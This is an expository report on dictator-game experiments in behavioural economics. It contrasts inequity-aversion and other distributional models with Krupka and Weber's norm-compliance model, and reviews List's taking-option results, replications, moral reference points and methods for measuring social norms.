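# Distributional preferences or norm compliance: what economic experiments show about human sharing, and which model artificial agents should copy

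## What are the two explanations of sharing, and where do their predictions differ?

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, alone decides how to divide money with a passive recipient. The two are normally strangers and play only once. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would keep everything, but most dictators give something away. Researchers have offered two explanations. The first is that people have distributional preferences, meaning they care who ends up with how much money, whatever action produced the result. The second is that people follow norms, meaning they care about doing what those around them consider appropriate, which in this game is to give some money away. Both explanations fit the ordinary dictator game, but their predictions differ when an experimenter alters it. That difference matters to anyone who wants to predict sharing in a new setting or build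 a rule for sharing into an artificial agent.

### The usual result

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder can refuse, in which case both get nothing. A generous offer may therefore come from kindness or from fear of refusal. In the dictator game the responder has no veto, so the proposer, called the dictator, has no refusal to fear. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, traces the first version in economics to Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, who in 1986 gave people a hypothetical choice between splitting $20 evenly with another student and keeping $18 of it. Three-quarters chose the even split. Robert Forsythe and colleagues later ran the game with real money and more amounts to choose from, and many replications followed. List reports that usually more than 60 percent of dictators give something,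 and that the mean gift is roughly 20 percent of the endowment, the sum being divided.

*Moral Costs and Rational Choice* (Cox, List and colleagues, 2024) puts the average gift somewhat higher, above 25 percent, citing Christoph Engel's 2011 survey of the literature. *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) describes the game as still a standard way to study concern for others, and reports a similar pattern, with 64 percent of the 33 dictators in its standard version giving something.

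These gifts show that many people are not purely selfish in the game, but they are not evidence against the economic theory of choice. Cox and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify what the goods are, so a person can have ordinary, consistent preferences over "my hamburgers and your hamburgers" just as over hamburgers and hotdogs. The open question is which good dictators are buying with the money they give away.

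### Caring about the distribution

The best-known distributional model is inequity aversion, in which a person loses utility from having less than others and also from having more. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published it in 1999. For two players, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, give a person with payoff x₁, facing another person with payoff x₂, the utility

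U = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

Each "max" term equals the gap between the two payoffs when the gap runs in that term's direction, and zero otherwise, so at most one penalty applies at a time. The weight α is the loss per dollar of being behind, and β is the loss per dollar of being ahead. For someone with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, having $8 while the other person has $2 is worth 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2, and having $2 while the other has $8 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.

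Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1. Someone with a negative β would enjoy being better off than others. Fehr and Schmidt think such people exist but leave them out because they have virtually no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the experiments the paper considers. Someone with β = 1 would burn a dollar just to shrink their own lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would pay a dollar to cut a richer opponent's payoff by $1.25.

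In the dictator game, giving away a dollar lowers the giver's payoff by a dollar and raises the recipient's by a dollar, so the gap between them narrows by two. The gift therefore changes the giver's utility by 2β − 1, which is positive only if β exceeds ½.

The model uses equality as its reference point because participants in laboratory experiments arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles by chance. Fehr and Schmidt do not claim to know why α and β are positive, and they allow that in some games the two weights may reflect a wish to reward good intentions or punish bad ones. In the dictator game, the recipient is passive and has shown no intentions, so the function depends only on the final payoffs and not on the action that produced them.

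Other distributional models share that feature. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a form of inequity aversion in which people compare their own payoff with the group's average instead of with each member's. In models of altruism, such as James Andreoni and John Miller's, the giver values the other person's money and trades it off against their own. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, expresses how a person weighs their own payoff against another's, usually as an angle. With one's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, a person at 0° cares only about their own money, a person at 45° weighs both payoffs equally, and a person below 0° would give up money to make the other poorer. For an angle θ, the corresponding utility is cos θ times one's own payoff plus sin θ times the other's.

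### Caring about what is appropriate

The rival model, which Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber set out in 2013, explains sharing as compliance with social norms. Following the philosopher Jon Elster, they treat social norms as rules about what people should or should not do. Because these norms apply to actions, two actions with the same result can fall under different norms. Members of a group must also jointly recognise a norm and expect one another to know it.

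Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, separate two things that everyday speech runs together. An injunctive norm is a shared judgement of what one should or should not do. A descriptive norm is a shared belief about what people usually do. Drivers on a given road may all believe that most of them speed and also agree that nobody should. In a dictator game, the belief that most people hand over about a fifth would be descriptive, and the judgement that one ought to hand over half would be injunctive. Krupka and Weber accept that both kinds influence behaviour, but their model uses only the injunctive kind. The utility of an action a is

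u(a) = V(money from a) + γN(a)

V is the value the person places on the money, and it rises with the amount. In the simplest case, it is a constant weight m times the number of dollars. N(a) is how appropriate the group considers the action, from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate). Norm sensitivity, γ, is the weight the person gives to appropriateness. If γ = 0, the person always takes the most profitable action. As γ grows, the person will give up more money to avoid an action the group considers inappropriate.

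N rates every available action, not just the most appropriate one. In Krupka and Weber's example, being on time is the most appropriate behaviour both at a funeral and when meeting friends at a bar, but arriving five minutes late is worse at the funeral. Similarly, the most appropriate action may be the same in two sharing games while giving nothing is worse in one than in the other, and that difference alone can change what people choose.

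Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, place this function in a family of similar models that economists have proposed since 2007, and treat distributional models as special cases of it. Where the norm favours equality, a norm-follower will behave exactly like an inequity-averse person. The ordinary dictator game therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a gift of half the money can come from a high β or, where people think that half is right, from a high γ.

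### A prediction that separates them

List's version of the game makes the difference between the predictions easy to calculate. He gave both players $5 and gave the dictator another $5. The dictator could pass on any part of the extra $5 in steps of 50 cents. A dictator who gives g ends with 10 − g, and the recipient ends with 5 + g. Both end with $7.50 when g is $2.50.

Below that point the dictator is ahead by 5 − 2g, and the Fehr-Schmidt utility is

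U = (10 − g) − β(5 − 2g) = 10 − 5β + (2β − 1)g

This is a straight line in g with slope 2β − 1. If β is above ½, utility rises until g = $2.50. Beyond that the dictator has less than the recipient, and each further dollar given lowers utility by 1 + 2α, so the dictator gives exactly $2.50. If β is below ½, utility falls from the first dollar, and the dictator gives nothing. The model therefore predicts that dictators give either $2.50 or nothing, except for the rare dictator with β exactly ½, who is indifferent among all amounts from zero to $2.50.

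Now suppose the experimenter adds a taking option, which lets the dictator remove money from the recipient. Taking $1 is the same as setting g = −1, which leaves the dictator with $11 and the recipient with $4. The dictator still has more than the recipient, so the same formula applies and the line extends to the left. The table shows the utilities for two dictators, both with α = 1.

| Choice | Dictator's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Utility if β = 0.3 | Utility if β = 0.7 |
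|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take $1 | $11.00 | $4.00 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| Give nothing | $10.00 | $5.00 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Give $1 | $9.00 | $6.00 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Give $2.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Give $5 | $5.00 | $10.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The dictator with β = 0.3 gives nothing in the original game and takes the dollar when taking is allowed. The dictator with β = 0.7 gives $2.50 in both games, because this person prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing, and giving nothing to taking. The new option should change the choices only of people who gave nothing before, so the share of dictators who give a positive amount should stay the same.

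Gifts in the ordinary dictator game cluster less tightly at zero and one half than the straight-line model implies. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that in the data of Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, another 20 percent gave half, and the remaining 60 percent gave something in between. To account for this, Fehr and Schmidt let the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the gap. If the penalty is the squared gap divided by 12, utility in List's game becomes (10 − g) − (5 − 2g)²/12, which peaks at a gift of exactly $1. This dictator gets a utility of 8.25 from giving a dollar, about 7.92 from giving nothing and about 6.92 from taking a dollar. The revised model therefore predicts a modest gift, and adding the option to take does not change it.

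### Why the prediction is so general

In both the straight-line and the curved versions, preferences over outcomes are convex, meaning that a mixture of two divisions is always at least as good as the worse of the two. Someone who likes $9 for themselves and $6 for the other person as much as $11 and $4 must then like $10 and $5 at least as much as either. According to Cox and colleagues, the inequity-aversion models and the standard altruism models all have this property. A utility function built from a social value orientation angle also gives convex preferences, because it is linear in the two payoffs.

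In List's game the two payoffs always add up to $15, so the options lie on a straight line, with taking at one end and the largest gift at the other. *Testing the Framework of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Levati, Nicholas and Rai, 2011) shows that if a person's preferences are convex, their ranking of options on such a line has a single peak, meaning that options get steadily worse as one moves away from the favourite in either direction. *Testing the single-peakedness of other-regarding preferences* (Levati, Nicholas and Rai, 2014) revises the result to also allow a flat top, for people who are indifferent among several neighbouring options.

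If preferences are convex, a dictator who strictly prefers giving $2 to giving nothing will not switch to taking $1 when taking is allowed. If the dictator did switch, taking $1 would have to be at least as good as giving $2. Giving nothing lies between these two options on the line, so by convexity it would be at least as good as the worse of them, which is giving $2. That contradicts the dictator's strict preference for giving $2 over giving nothing. The proof does not depend on the values of α and β or on a dislike of inequality.

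Convexity rules out some consistent preferences. Levati and colleagues describe a dictator with $20 who can give $10, $5 or nothing, and who likes giving $10 best, nothing second and $5 least. This person wants either to be fully fair or to keep all the money. A distributional model could allow this ranking by giving up convexity, but the standard models do not.

### Two ways to test

One test is therefore to enlarge the choice set, as List and others have done. If the share of givers falls when taking becomes possible, that counts against every distributional model with convex preferences. Models without convexity could still explain the result. A dictator might like taking $5 best, an even split second and the in-between outcome of giving nothing least. This dictator would share when taking is impossible and take when it is possible. As Cox and colleagues note, choice can be rational without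 being convex. Ties aside, the only switch that a fixed ranking of outcomes rules out is from giving something in the small set to giving exactly nothing in the large one, because giving nothing was available both times.

The norm model does allow that switch, as an example with invented ratings for List's game shows. The dictator has m = 1 and γ = 2, and the example ignores amounts between $0 and $2.50. Giving $2.50 is rated 0.8 and giving nothing −0.8. The gift is then worth 7.5 + 1.6 = 9.1 and keeping everything 10 − 1.6 = 8.4, so the dictator gives. Now the dictator can also take a dollar, which is rated −0.9. If giving nothing looks less bad by comparison and its rating rises to −0.2, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.4 = 9.6, taking a dollar 11 − 1.8 = 9.2, and the gift still 9.1. The dictator now neither gives nor takes, even though γ is the same.

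The other test holds the final payoffs constant and changes the action. Games that offer the same final divisions through different actions or descriptions are payoff-equivalent. Cox and colleagues discuss a design with $20 to divide in which the experimenter varies only who holds the money at the start. When the dictator starts with all of it, leaving the recipient with $5 means giving $5. When the recipient starts with all of it, the same result means taking $15. The possible outcomes are identical, so a person with a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes must pick the same division both times, whether or not their preferences are convex. This makes it the harder of the two tests for distributional models to pass. In the norm model, the two actions can have different ratings, so Krupka and Weber expect people to choose differently if their γ is large enough for the change in ratings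 to outweigh the money at stake.

A defender of distributional preferences could also reply that β varies between a giving game and a taking game. Fehr and Schmidt think it likely that a person's inequity aversion differs between personal matters with a friend and a business deal with a stranger. Letting β vary in this way would help the formula fit the results, but a β that changes with the description of the action is no longer a preference over outcomes alone.

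The norm model has the opposite problem. It predicts a change in behaviour only if N changes, so someone free to choose N after seeing the results could fit almost anything. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov report the complaint that such models leave researchers too many "modeler degrees of freedom". One answer is to measure N separately, by asking people who do not play the game to rate its actions. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov instead derive N from the payoffs. In their theory, each person is dissatisfied with an outcome to the extent that other possible outcomes would have paid them more, and the most appropriate outcome is the one with the least total dissatisfaction. If utility is simply money, the most appropriate choice in List's game is the midpoint of the range, which is a gift of $2.50 when dictators can give up to $5 and no gift when they can also take up to $5. The basic theory considers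 only outcomes, so it makes a prediction for the enlarged choice set but not for cases when only the action changes. To cover those cases, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov add weights for who owned the money first.

If the distributional models failed either test, that would not by itself establish the norm model. *Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) raised the possibility that giving is partly an artefact of demand characteristics, cues in an experiment that tell participants what behaviour the experimenter seems to expect. Handing someone money and then asking how much they would like to pass on strongly suggests that the experimenter expects giving, and adding a button for taking suggests that the experimenter expects some taking. A participant who follows these cues would change behaviour in the same direction as one who follows a norm from ordinary life.

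## What happens to giving when dictators may also take?

Fewer dictators give money when they can also take some from the recipient, and in several experiments the share of givers falls by half or more. List showed this with a game in which both players receive $5 and the dictator receives another $5 to divide. When dictators could only give, 17 of 24 gave something. When they could also take $1, 16 of 46 gave, and when they could take up to $5, 5 of 50 did. Inequity aversion and the other convex distributional models predict no change in the share of givers.

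### List's experiment

The participants were undergraduates at the University of Maryland, and each played only one version of the game. Dictators and recipients sat in separate rooms and had no contact with each other. In a fourth version, everyone first spent 30 minutes sorting and handling mail for a charity's fund-raising campaign. Dictators earned $10 for this and recipients $5, the same sums as in the other versions, and dictators could again give or take up to $5.

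| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Median transfer | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.00 | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Could also take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | $0.00 | −$1.00 |

The mean transfer could fall even if dictators had distributional preferences, because those who would have liked to take money all along can now do so. The evidence against such preferences is the number of dictators who stopped giving. Cox and colleagues point out that 29 percent of dictators gave nothing in the giving-only version. If preferences were convex, only these dictators would want to take the dollar, so the share who either took it or gave nothing would still be 29 percent, but it was 65 percent.

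The baseline had only 24 dictators, so the 95 percent confidence interval around the 71 percent who gave is wide, from roughly 51 to 85 percent. The interval for the $1 version runs from about 23 to 49 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The 71 percent is also close to the share of givers in most dictator games.

Many dictators still avoided the most selfish choice. In the $5 version the median dictator took $4.50, so at most half took the full $5. List attributes this restraint to a moral cost, the utility people lose by behaving selfishly, which they weigh against the money. If this cost were the same whatever the amount taken, people with a cost below $1 would take $1 when that was the limit, and people with a cost below $5 would take $5 when allowed. Nearly twice as many dictators took $5 in the $5 version as took $1 in the $1 version. List suspects that with full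 anonymity and suitable wording, nearly everyone would take the full $5.

When the players had earned their money, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took, and 13 of the 47 took something. In the unearned $5 version, at least half of the dictators took $4.50 or more. The possible final payoffs were the same in both versions, so someone who cared only about final payoffs would have had no reason to act differently. People may care whether each player's share matches what that player earned. Such a preference is about distribution, but a formula based only on final payoffs, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, cannot represent it.

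### Other experiments with a taking option

Nicholas Bardsley ran similar experiments before List did. In the version closest to List's, the dictator could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. List reports that Bardsley also found people less willing to give when they could take. Cox and colleagues count both Bardsley's and List's data as clearly inconsistent with convex preferences.

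The largest replication used Danish adults aged 21 to 84 instead of students. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, repeated List's giving-only and $5 versions over the internet with higher stakes. The two players shared 300 kroner, about $50, of which the dictator provisionally held 200. The share of dictators who gave fell from 73.9 to 33.9 percent when they could also take up to 100 kroner. The drop did not differ significantly by gender, age or education. Neither the other player nor the experimenters could tell who had made which choice, yet the median dictator who could take money neither gave nor took any. This result counts against List's suspicion that nearly everyone would take the maximum under full anonymity, although Danish adults may differ from Maryland students.

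Halliday (2011), in *Rarer Actions*, ran the game at the University of Cape Town with a third person who could pay to reduce the dictator's earnings, which gave dictators a selfish reason to behave well. The share of dictators who gave still fell from about 65 to 29 percent when they could take the recipient's 20-point show-up fee.

| Experiment | Gave when only giving was possible | Gave when taking was also possible |
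|---|---|---|
| List, $1 option | 71% of 24 | 35% of 46 |
| List, $5 option | 71% of 24 | 10% of 50 |
| Cappelen and colleagues, unearned money | 74% of 111 | 34% of 109 |
| Cappelen and colleagues, earned money | 71% of 106 | 36% of 104 |
| Halliday, with a third-party punisher | 65% of 34 | 29% of 31 |
| Abraham and Krčál, passive recipients | 64% of 33 | 42% of 38 |
| Abraham and Krčál, recipients who chose to play | 50% of 36 | 43% of 37 |

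Engel's 2011 survey of dictator games reported that a taking option had no statistically significant effect on giving. In *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, Zhang and Ortmann (2013) repeated his analysis and found a significant negative effect. They traced the discrepancy to the way Engel had coded the option, though most of his other results held up.

Giving fell in all these experiments, though by very different amounts. Even in Denmark, about a third of dictators gave money away when they could have taken some, so some people may still have standard distributional preferences. But the drop shows that many people who give in the ordinary game do not behave as those preferences predict, and researchers disagree about why.

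### Whose money is it?

Dictators may be unsure who is entitled to the money, since it comes from the experimenter and nobody has worked for it. An option to take the recipient's share might suggest that the dictator has a right to all of it. Someone who would otherwise share because both players seemed to have an equal claim could then take the money without feeling guilty.

Cappelen and colleagues tested this explanation with two further versions in which both players first earned 150 kroner each by counting orange cells in grids. Because they earned the same amount for the same work, the list of options should no longer have affected views of who was entitled to what. The share of givers still fell from 70.8 to 35.6 percent when dictators could also take.

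The drop was about 35 percentage points with earned money and 40 with unearned money. The 5-point difference has a standard error of 9, so it could easily be chance. The best estimate is that uncertainty about entitlement explains little of the drop, but the experiment cannot rule out a partial role. At one end of the 95 percent confidence interval, earning the money would have shrunk the 40-point drop by about 23 points, which is more than half.

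Earning the money sharply reduced taking in List's Maryland experiment but not in Denmark, where dictators who could take money took an average of 24 kroner when the players had earned it and 21 kroner when they had not. The starting divisions may explain the difference. In Maryland, each player started with what they had earned, so a dictator who did nothing respected both players' earnings. In Denmark, both players had earned 150 kroner but the dictator provisionally held 200, so a dictator who did nothing left the recipient with less than they had earned. If so, earning money reduces taking only if the starting division reflects what each player earned.

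### Kindness relative to the available range

People may also judge how kind an action is by comparing it with the other actions available. Giving nothing is the most selfish act when dictators can only give, but it is fairly considerate when they could have taken $5. Cox and colleagues give the example of someone who divides $10 and keeps $6. Leaving the other person $4 looks generous if that person could have ended up with nothing, but it is the most selfish division possible if the rules guaranteed them at least $4.

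In the simplest version of this explanation, people settle at a fixed point between the most selfish and the most generous option. The averages in List's unearned versions come close to this. The mean transfer was 27 percent of the way up from the most selfish option in the giving-only version, 22 percent with the $1 option and 25 percent with the $5 option. But it was 40 percent of the way up in the earned version, which had the same range as the unearned $5 version, so the range cannot be all that matters. The Danish averages do not fit either. With unearned money, the mean transfer was 29 percent of the way up when dictators could only give and 39 percent when they could also take.

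Halliday looked at the largest gifts. If people shifted their choices downwards along with the bottom of the range, the largest gift should have become smaller when dictators could also take. Instead, it rose from 35 points to 40. Among dictators who gave, the average gift also rose, from 17 percent of their 80 points to about 26 percent. These figures are rough because only 22 dictators gave without the option to take and 9 with it, but they suggest that the people who stopped giving were those who would have given small amounts.

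That pattern fits a related explanation, which List and Cappelen et al. both consider. Some people may give only to show that they are not entirely selfish. In the ordinary game, they have to give at least a little to show this. When taking is possible, they can show it by leaving the recipient's money alone. In the Danish experiment, nobody else could link a choice to the person who made it, so dictators with this motive must mostly have wanted to reassure themselves.

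### Impure altruism

Another explanation is that dictators still care about the recipient's money but also enjoy the act of giving. Economists call this combination impure altruism, and the enjoyment "warm glow". *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2014) showed that impure altruism could explain recipients' lower payoffs in List's experiment if declining to take money is equivalent to giving it.

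In their example, a dictator with $10 can take up to $5 from a recipient with $5. If the dictator takes $3, the payoffs are $13 and $2. A selfish dictator would have taken all $5 and ended with $15. By leaving $2 untaken, this dictator has given up $2 and made the recipient $2 better off, just as a gift of $2 would. On this view, a dictator who neither gives nor takes has already given up $5, should feel as much warm glow as someone who gives away the whole $5 in the ordinary game, and so has less reason to give more.

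Korenok and colleagues tested whether leaving a dollar untaken is equivalent to giving one. They used a set of payoff-equivalent games in which the players had $20 between them and only the starting division varied. If the two acts feel the same to the dictator, the dictator should choose the same final division every time.

The amount dictators left recipients depended on how the money was divided at the start. According to Cox and colleagues, recipients ended with an average of $4.05, $5.01, $5.61, $6.59 and $6.31 as their starting share rose from none of the money to all of it. Every pair of averages differed significantly except the last two. Korenok and colleagues conclude that the discomfort of taking is stronger than the pleasure of giving, and that impure altruism in this form does not explain List's result. The model could fit these results if it let people value giving a dollar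 differently from not taking one. It would then depend on the action as well as the outcome, as the norm model does.

Recipients got more here when dictators had to take, but this doesn't contradict List's result because the two experiments changed different things. List added options that were all worse for the recipient, while Korenok and colleagues kept the possible outcomes the same and changed who held the money first. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 experiments in which dictators take money that the recipient holds at the start, and left out experiments like List's that add a taking option. Dictators left recipients about 35.5 percent of the money in these games, against 27.5 percent in ordinary dictator games. Individual studies often found no significant difference, and a few found the opposite, as one would expect if the effect is real but modest.

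### Moral reference points

Cox and colleagues propose a single rule to cover both findings. They suppose that people judge a division against a moral reference point, which assigns an amount of money to each player:

r = λP + (1 − λ)e

Here e is the money each player holds at the start. P is each player's minimal expectation, the amount that player would get if the other received as much as the game allows. The weight λ can differ from person to person.

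In List's game the recipient always starts with $5. The recipient's minimal expectation is also $5 when dictators can only give, but it falls to $4 when they can take $1 and to zero when they can take $5. For a dictator who weights the starting money and the minimal expectation equally (λ = ½), the recipient's part of the reference point is $5, $4.50 and $2.50 in the three versions. The dictator's own part does not change. Cox and colleagues' main principle, moral monotonicity, is that when the reference point gets worse for one player and no worse for the other, choices may shift against the first player but not in that player's favour. In List's game this means less giving. In the games of Korenok and colleagues, the minimal expectation is zero for both players, but the recipient's part of the reference point rises when the recipient starts with more of the money, so recipients should get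 more.

Since these earlier results helped to inspire the theory, they are weak evidence for it. Cox and colleagues also ran a new experiment at Georgia State University, with 306 dictators and $30 for each pair. In one comparison, which closely follows List's, the dictator started with $19 and the recipient with $11. One group of 67 dictators could give up to $8, while another group of 82 could give or take up to $8. Dictators kept an estimated $2.20 or so more when taking was possible, even with takers counted as having given nothing so that taking alone could not produce a difference. If dictators had convex preferences, the estimate should have been about zero.

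The experiment also tried the reverse of List's change by adding options to give. Each dictator made choices in two games with the same starting division, one that allowed only taking and one that allowed both taking and giving. Dictators kept $20.53 on average when they could only take and $19.63 when they could also give. These averages exclude dictators who took nothing in the take-only game and gave in the other, because the take-only game did not let them give. Adding options to give thus seems to make people less selfish, which is consistent with the drop in generosity when options to take are added.

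Cox and colleagues treat the difference as evidence against any consistent ranking of outcomes, convex or not, but it is stronger evidence against convex preferences than against consistent ones. Under a consistent ranking, someone who takes $3 when giving is also possible should take exactly $3 when it is not. However, the averages also include anyone who gave when they could and took when they could not give. A person who likes an even split best, taking a lot second and leaving things alone least could make that switch with a consistent ranking.

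The other half of the theory did less well. When the possible outcomes were the same and only the starting money differed, dictators kept 12 cents more if they had to give than if they had to take, which was not a significant difference. The comparison included only 96 dictators, so the experiment could have missed an effect as modest as the one in Flage's data. A more basic limitation is that moral monotonicity predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Its prediction would have been equally correct if List's $1 option had reduced giving by two percentage points instead of 36.

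### Norms or demand characteristics

List's own explanation is that the taking option changes the social norm. A dictator who neither gives nor takes is no longer making the most selfish choice, so giving nothing becomes more appropriate. Two of the experiments provide indirect evidence on this.

In Halliday's experiment, third parties could spend up to 40 points on punishing the dictator, and each point they spent took three from the dictator. On average, they spent 5.7 points on a dictator who gave nothing when only giving was possible, 4.3 points on one who gave nothing when taking was possible, and 8.7 points on one who took the full 20 points. One would expect this order if the option to take makes giving nothing more acceptable, and if taking everything is worse than giving nothing. But the proportion of third parties who punished a dictator for giving nothing did not differ significantly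 between the two versions, so the evidence that giving nothing becomes more acceptable is only suggestive.

Abraham and Krčál asked dictators in Brno what they thought recipients expected of them. In the version closest to the ordinary game, dictators who could only give money believed that recipients expected a gift of about €1. Those who could also take money believed that recipients expected to lose about 70 cents. This large and significant change fits List's account. However, the dictators answered after choosing, so some who took money may have persuaded themselves that the recipient expected it.

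Demand characteristics could produce much of the same evidence. List writes that the ordinary set of options seems to "demand" a gift, so his account of norms overlaps with an explanation based on demand characteristics.

The earned version of List's game shows that the hint in the list of options cannot explain behaviour by itself. The options hinted at taking just as strongly as in the unearned $5 version, yet two-thirds of dictators left the money alone. A demand explanation is still possible, because half an hour of work may have suggested to participants that the experimenter expected them to respect earnings.

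In the Danish experiment, the experimenter was not visibly present and choices could not be linked to names, yet giving still fell by 40 percentage points. This makes it less plausible that dictators were trying to please a watching experimenter. But they still had a cue about what the experimenter might want, because they were explicitly told that they could take up to 100 kroner from the other participant. Halliday's third parties gave up their own money to punish people who took, which suggests that they did not see taking as just what the experiment called for. But the chance to punish is also a cue, so none of these designs fully separates following a norm from guessing what the experimenter wants.

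### When recipients choose to take part

Abraham and Krčál suspected that the taking option matters so much because the dictator game resembles nothing in ordinary life, so people look for cues in the list of options. They tried to make the game more like a request for help. The dictator started with €15 and the recipient with €5. The recipient could enter the game or stay out, in which case both kept what they had. In the comparison version, the recipient's entry was decided at random. Dictators could give up to €8, and some could also take up to €3.

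When recipients were passive, the share of dictators who gave fell from 64 to 42 percent once taking was possible, a drop just short of significance at the 5 percent level (p = 0.057). When recipients chose to enter, the share fell only from 50 to 43 percent, an effect Abraham and Krčál call negligible. They conclude that a game with voluntary entry may give a more stable measure of people's concern for others.

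The evidence for that conclusion is thin. A direct test found no significant difference between the two drops, as Abraham and Krčál acknowledge, and each version had fewer than 40 dictators. The drop was smaller with voluntary entry because fewer dictators gave in the giving-only games, where 50 percent gave to recipients who had chosen to enter and 64 percent gave to passive ones. When dictators could also take, the share who gave was nearly the same for both kinds of recipient, at 43 and 42 percent respectively. If voluntary entry had made dictators reveal a stable concern for others that the taking option normally hides, we would expect it to have increased giving in the games with taking.

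## How can appropriateness be measured separately from behaviour?

List explained the drop in giving by a change in the social norm, but his main evidence for that change was the drop itself, which makes the explanation circular. Krupka and Weber complain that economists usually bring in norms after the fact like this. They instead measure appropriateness by having people who do not play the game rate it. These ratings have worked well where people largely agree about what is right, but are harder to interpret where people disagree.

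Inferring a norm from choices also confuses the norm with how much people care about following it. A dictator who gives $1 may belong to a group that sees nothing wrong with small gifts (in the norm model, a high N for small gifts), or may know that the group disapproves and not care much (a low γ). Only a separate measure of N can distinguish these explanations.

### The Krupka-Weber method

Krupka and Weber recruited 199 raters in Pittsburgh and Michigan. They first worked through an example about someone who finds a wallet in a coffee shop. They then read a description of a dictator game, which listed the dictator's eleven possible choices and how much money each player would receive from each. They rated every choice as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate, then did the same for four or five other versions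 of the game. At the end, the experimenters drew one version and one choice at random. Raters earned an extra $5 in Pittsburgh, or $10 in Michigan, if their rating of that choice was the most common one in their session.

Krupka and Weber calculate N from the answers by scoring the four ratings −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and taking the average. If 60 out of 100 raters call an action very inappropriate, 30 call it somewhat inappropriate and 10 call it somewhat appropriate, its N is (−60 − 10 + 3.3)/100, or about −0.67. The scoring assumes the four ratings are equally spaced, although the raters have only put them in order.

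The payment is meant to make raters report the group's judgement instead of their own. Someone who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money still earns the bonus only by giving the most common answer. Any of the four ratings would earn the same bonus if most people chose it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who need to match each other's answers look for a focal point, an answer that stands out to everyone. If the group agrees that keeping everything is wrong, that shared view is an obvious focal point.

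Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because raters might have chosen it just because it was in the middle. They used four ratings because fewer would have blurred differences between actions, and more would have made it too hard for raters to match each other's answers.

### Asking for personal views first

Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced a different method in 2009. *Experimental methods*, a 2025 review of norm measurement by Charness, Dimant, Krupka and colleagues, describes its two steps. Participants first answer yes or no to whether they personally think a dictator should split the money about equally. They then guess how many others said yes, and earn money if they are right. The first answer is unpaid because nobody can check a personal opinion.

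The method reflects Bicchieri's theory of norms, in which people prefer to follow a rule provided that enough others follow it and expect them to follow it too. It can also reveal when people misjudge each other. Suppose that 30 percent of participants think dictators should split equally, but most participants guess that 80 percent do. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people privately reject a norm that they wrongly believe others support. The Krupka-Weber ratings would measure only the belief about others.

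The two-step method has drawbacks for testing the norm model. In its original form, it covers only one action, chosen by the researcher, whereas the model needs a value of N for every action. According to Charness and colleagues, it can also suggest that a norm exists when people find every action acceptable. On sensitive topics, participants may give a respectable rather than honest answer in the first step, and others may allow for this when they guess those answers. One test of this last problem found only a small, non-significant effect.

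The two methods seem to agree when they use the same scale. Lane and others used a four-point scale for both and obtained consistent results, although the shared scale may account for some of the agreement. In a working paper, Aycinena and others compared both with a newer method, in which participants divide 100 tokens among the actions according to moral worth and then predict how others divided theirs. All three methods detected norms that the researchers could confirm independently. The Krupka-Weber ratings predicted behaviour best within a norm-dependent utility model, which is how this report uses them.

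Paying the raters may matter less than the theory implies. Charness and colleagues cite two studies in which raters gave virtually the same answers about dictator games with and without a bonus for matching. A larger study in 2025 found that payment modestly improved the answers, and reduced bias when raters had a self-serving reason to answer inaccurately. Most raters apparently just say what they think others consider appropriate. That is reassuring about the ratings, but it makes the incentive to match a weaker reason for trusting them.

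### Ratings by dictators, recipients and outsiders

If the ratings measure a shared norm, they should not depend on whether the rater gained or lost from the game. A dictator who has just kept all the money has a motive to call this acceptable. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, tested whether having a stake changes the ratings, using 114 students in Maastricht. Seventy-six first played a dictator game with €10, half as dictators, and learned the outcome before rating the dictator's options. The other 38 only read about the game. Each rater could earn €10 for matching the rating of one other person in the same role.

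| Dictator's gift | Mean rating by outsiders | Mean rating by dictators | Mean rating by recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| €2 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| €4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| €5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| €8 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| €10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

None of the differences between the groups was significant, even at the 10 percent level. With 38 raters in each group, the tests could have missed a modest difference, but the dictators showed no sign of excusing themselves. They rated giving nothing slightly more harshly than the outsiders did. The outsiders' ratings were close to those Krupka and Weber collected in the United States.

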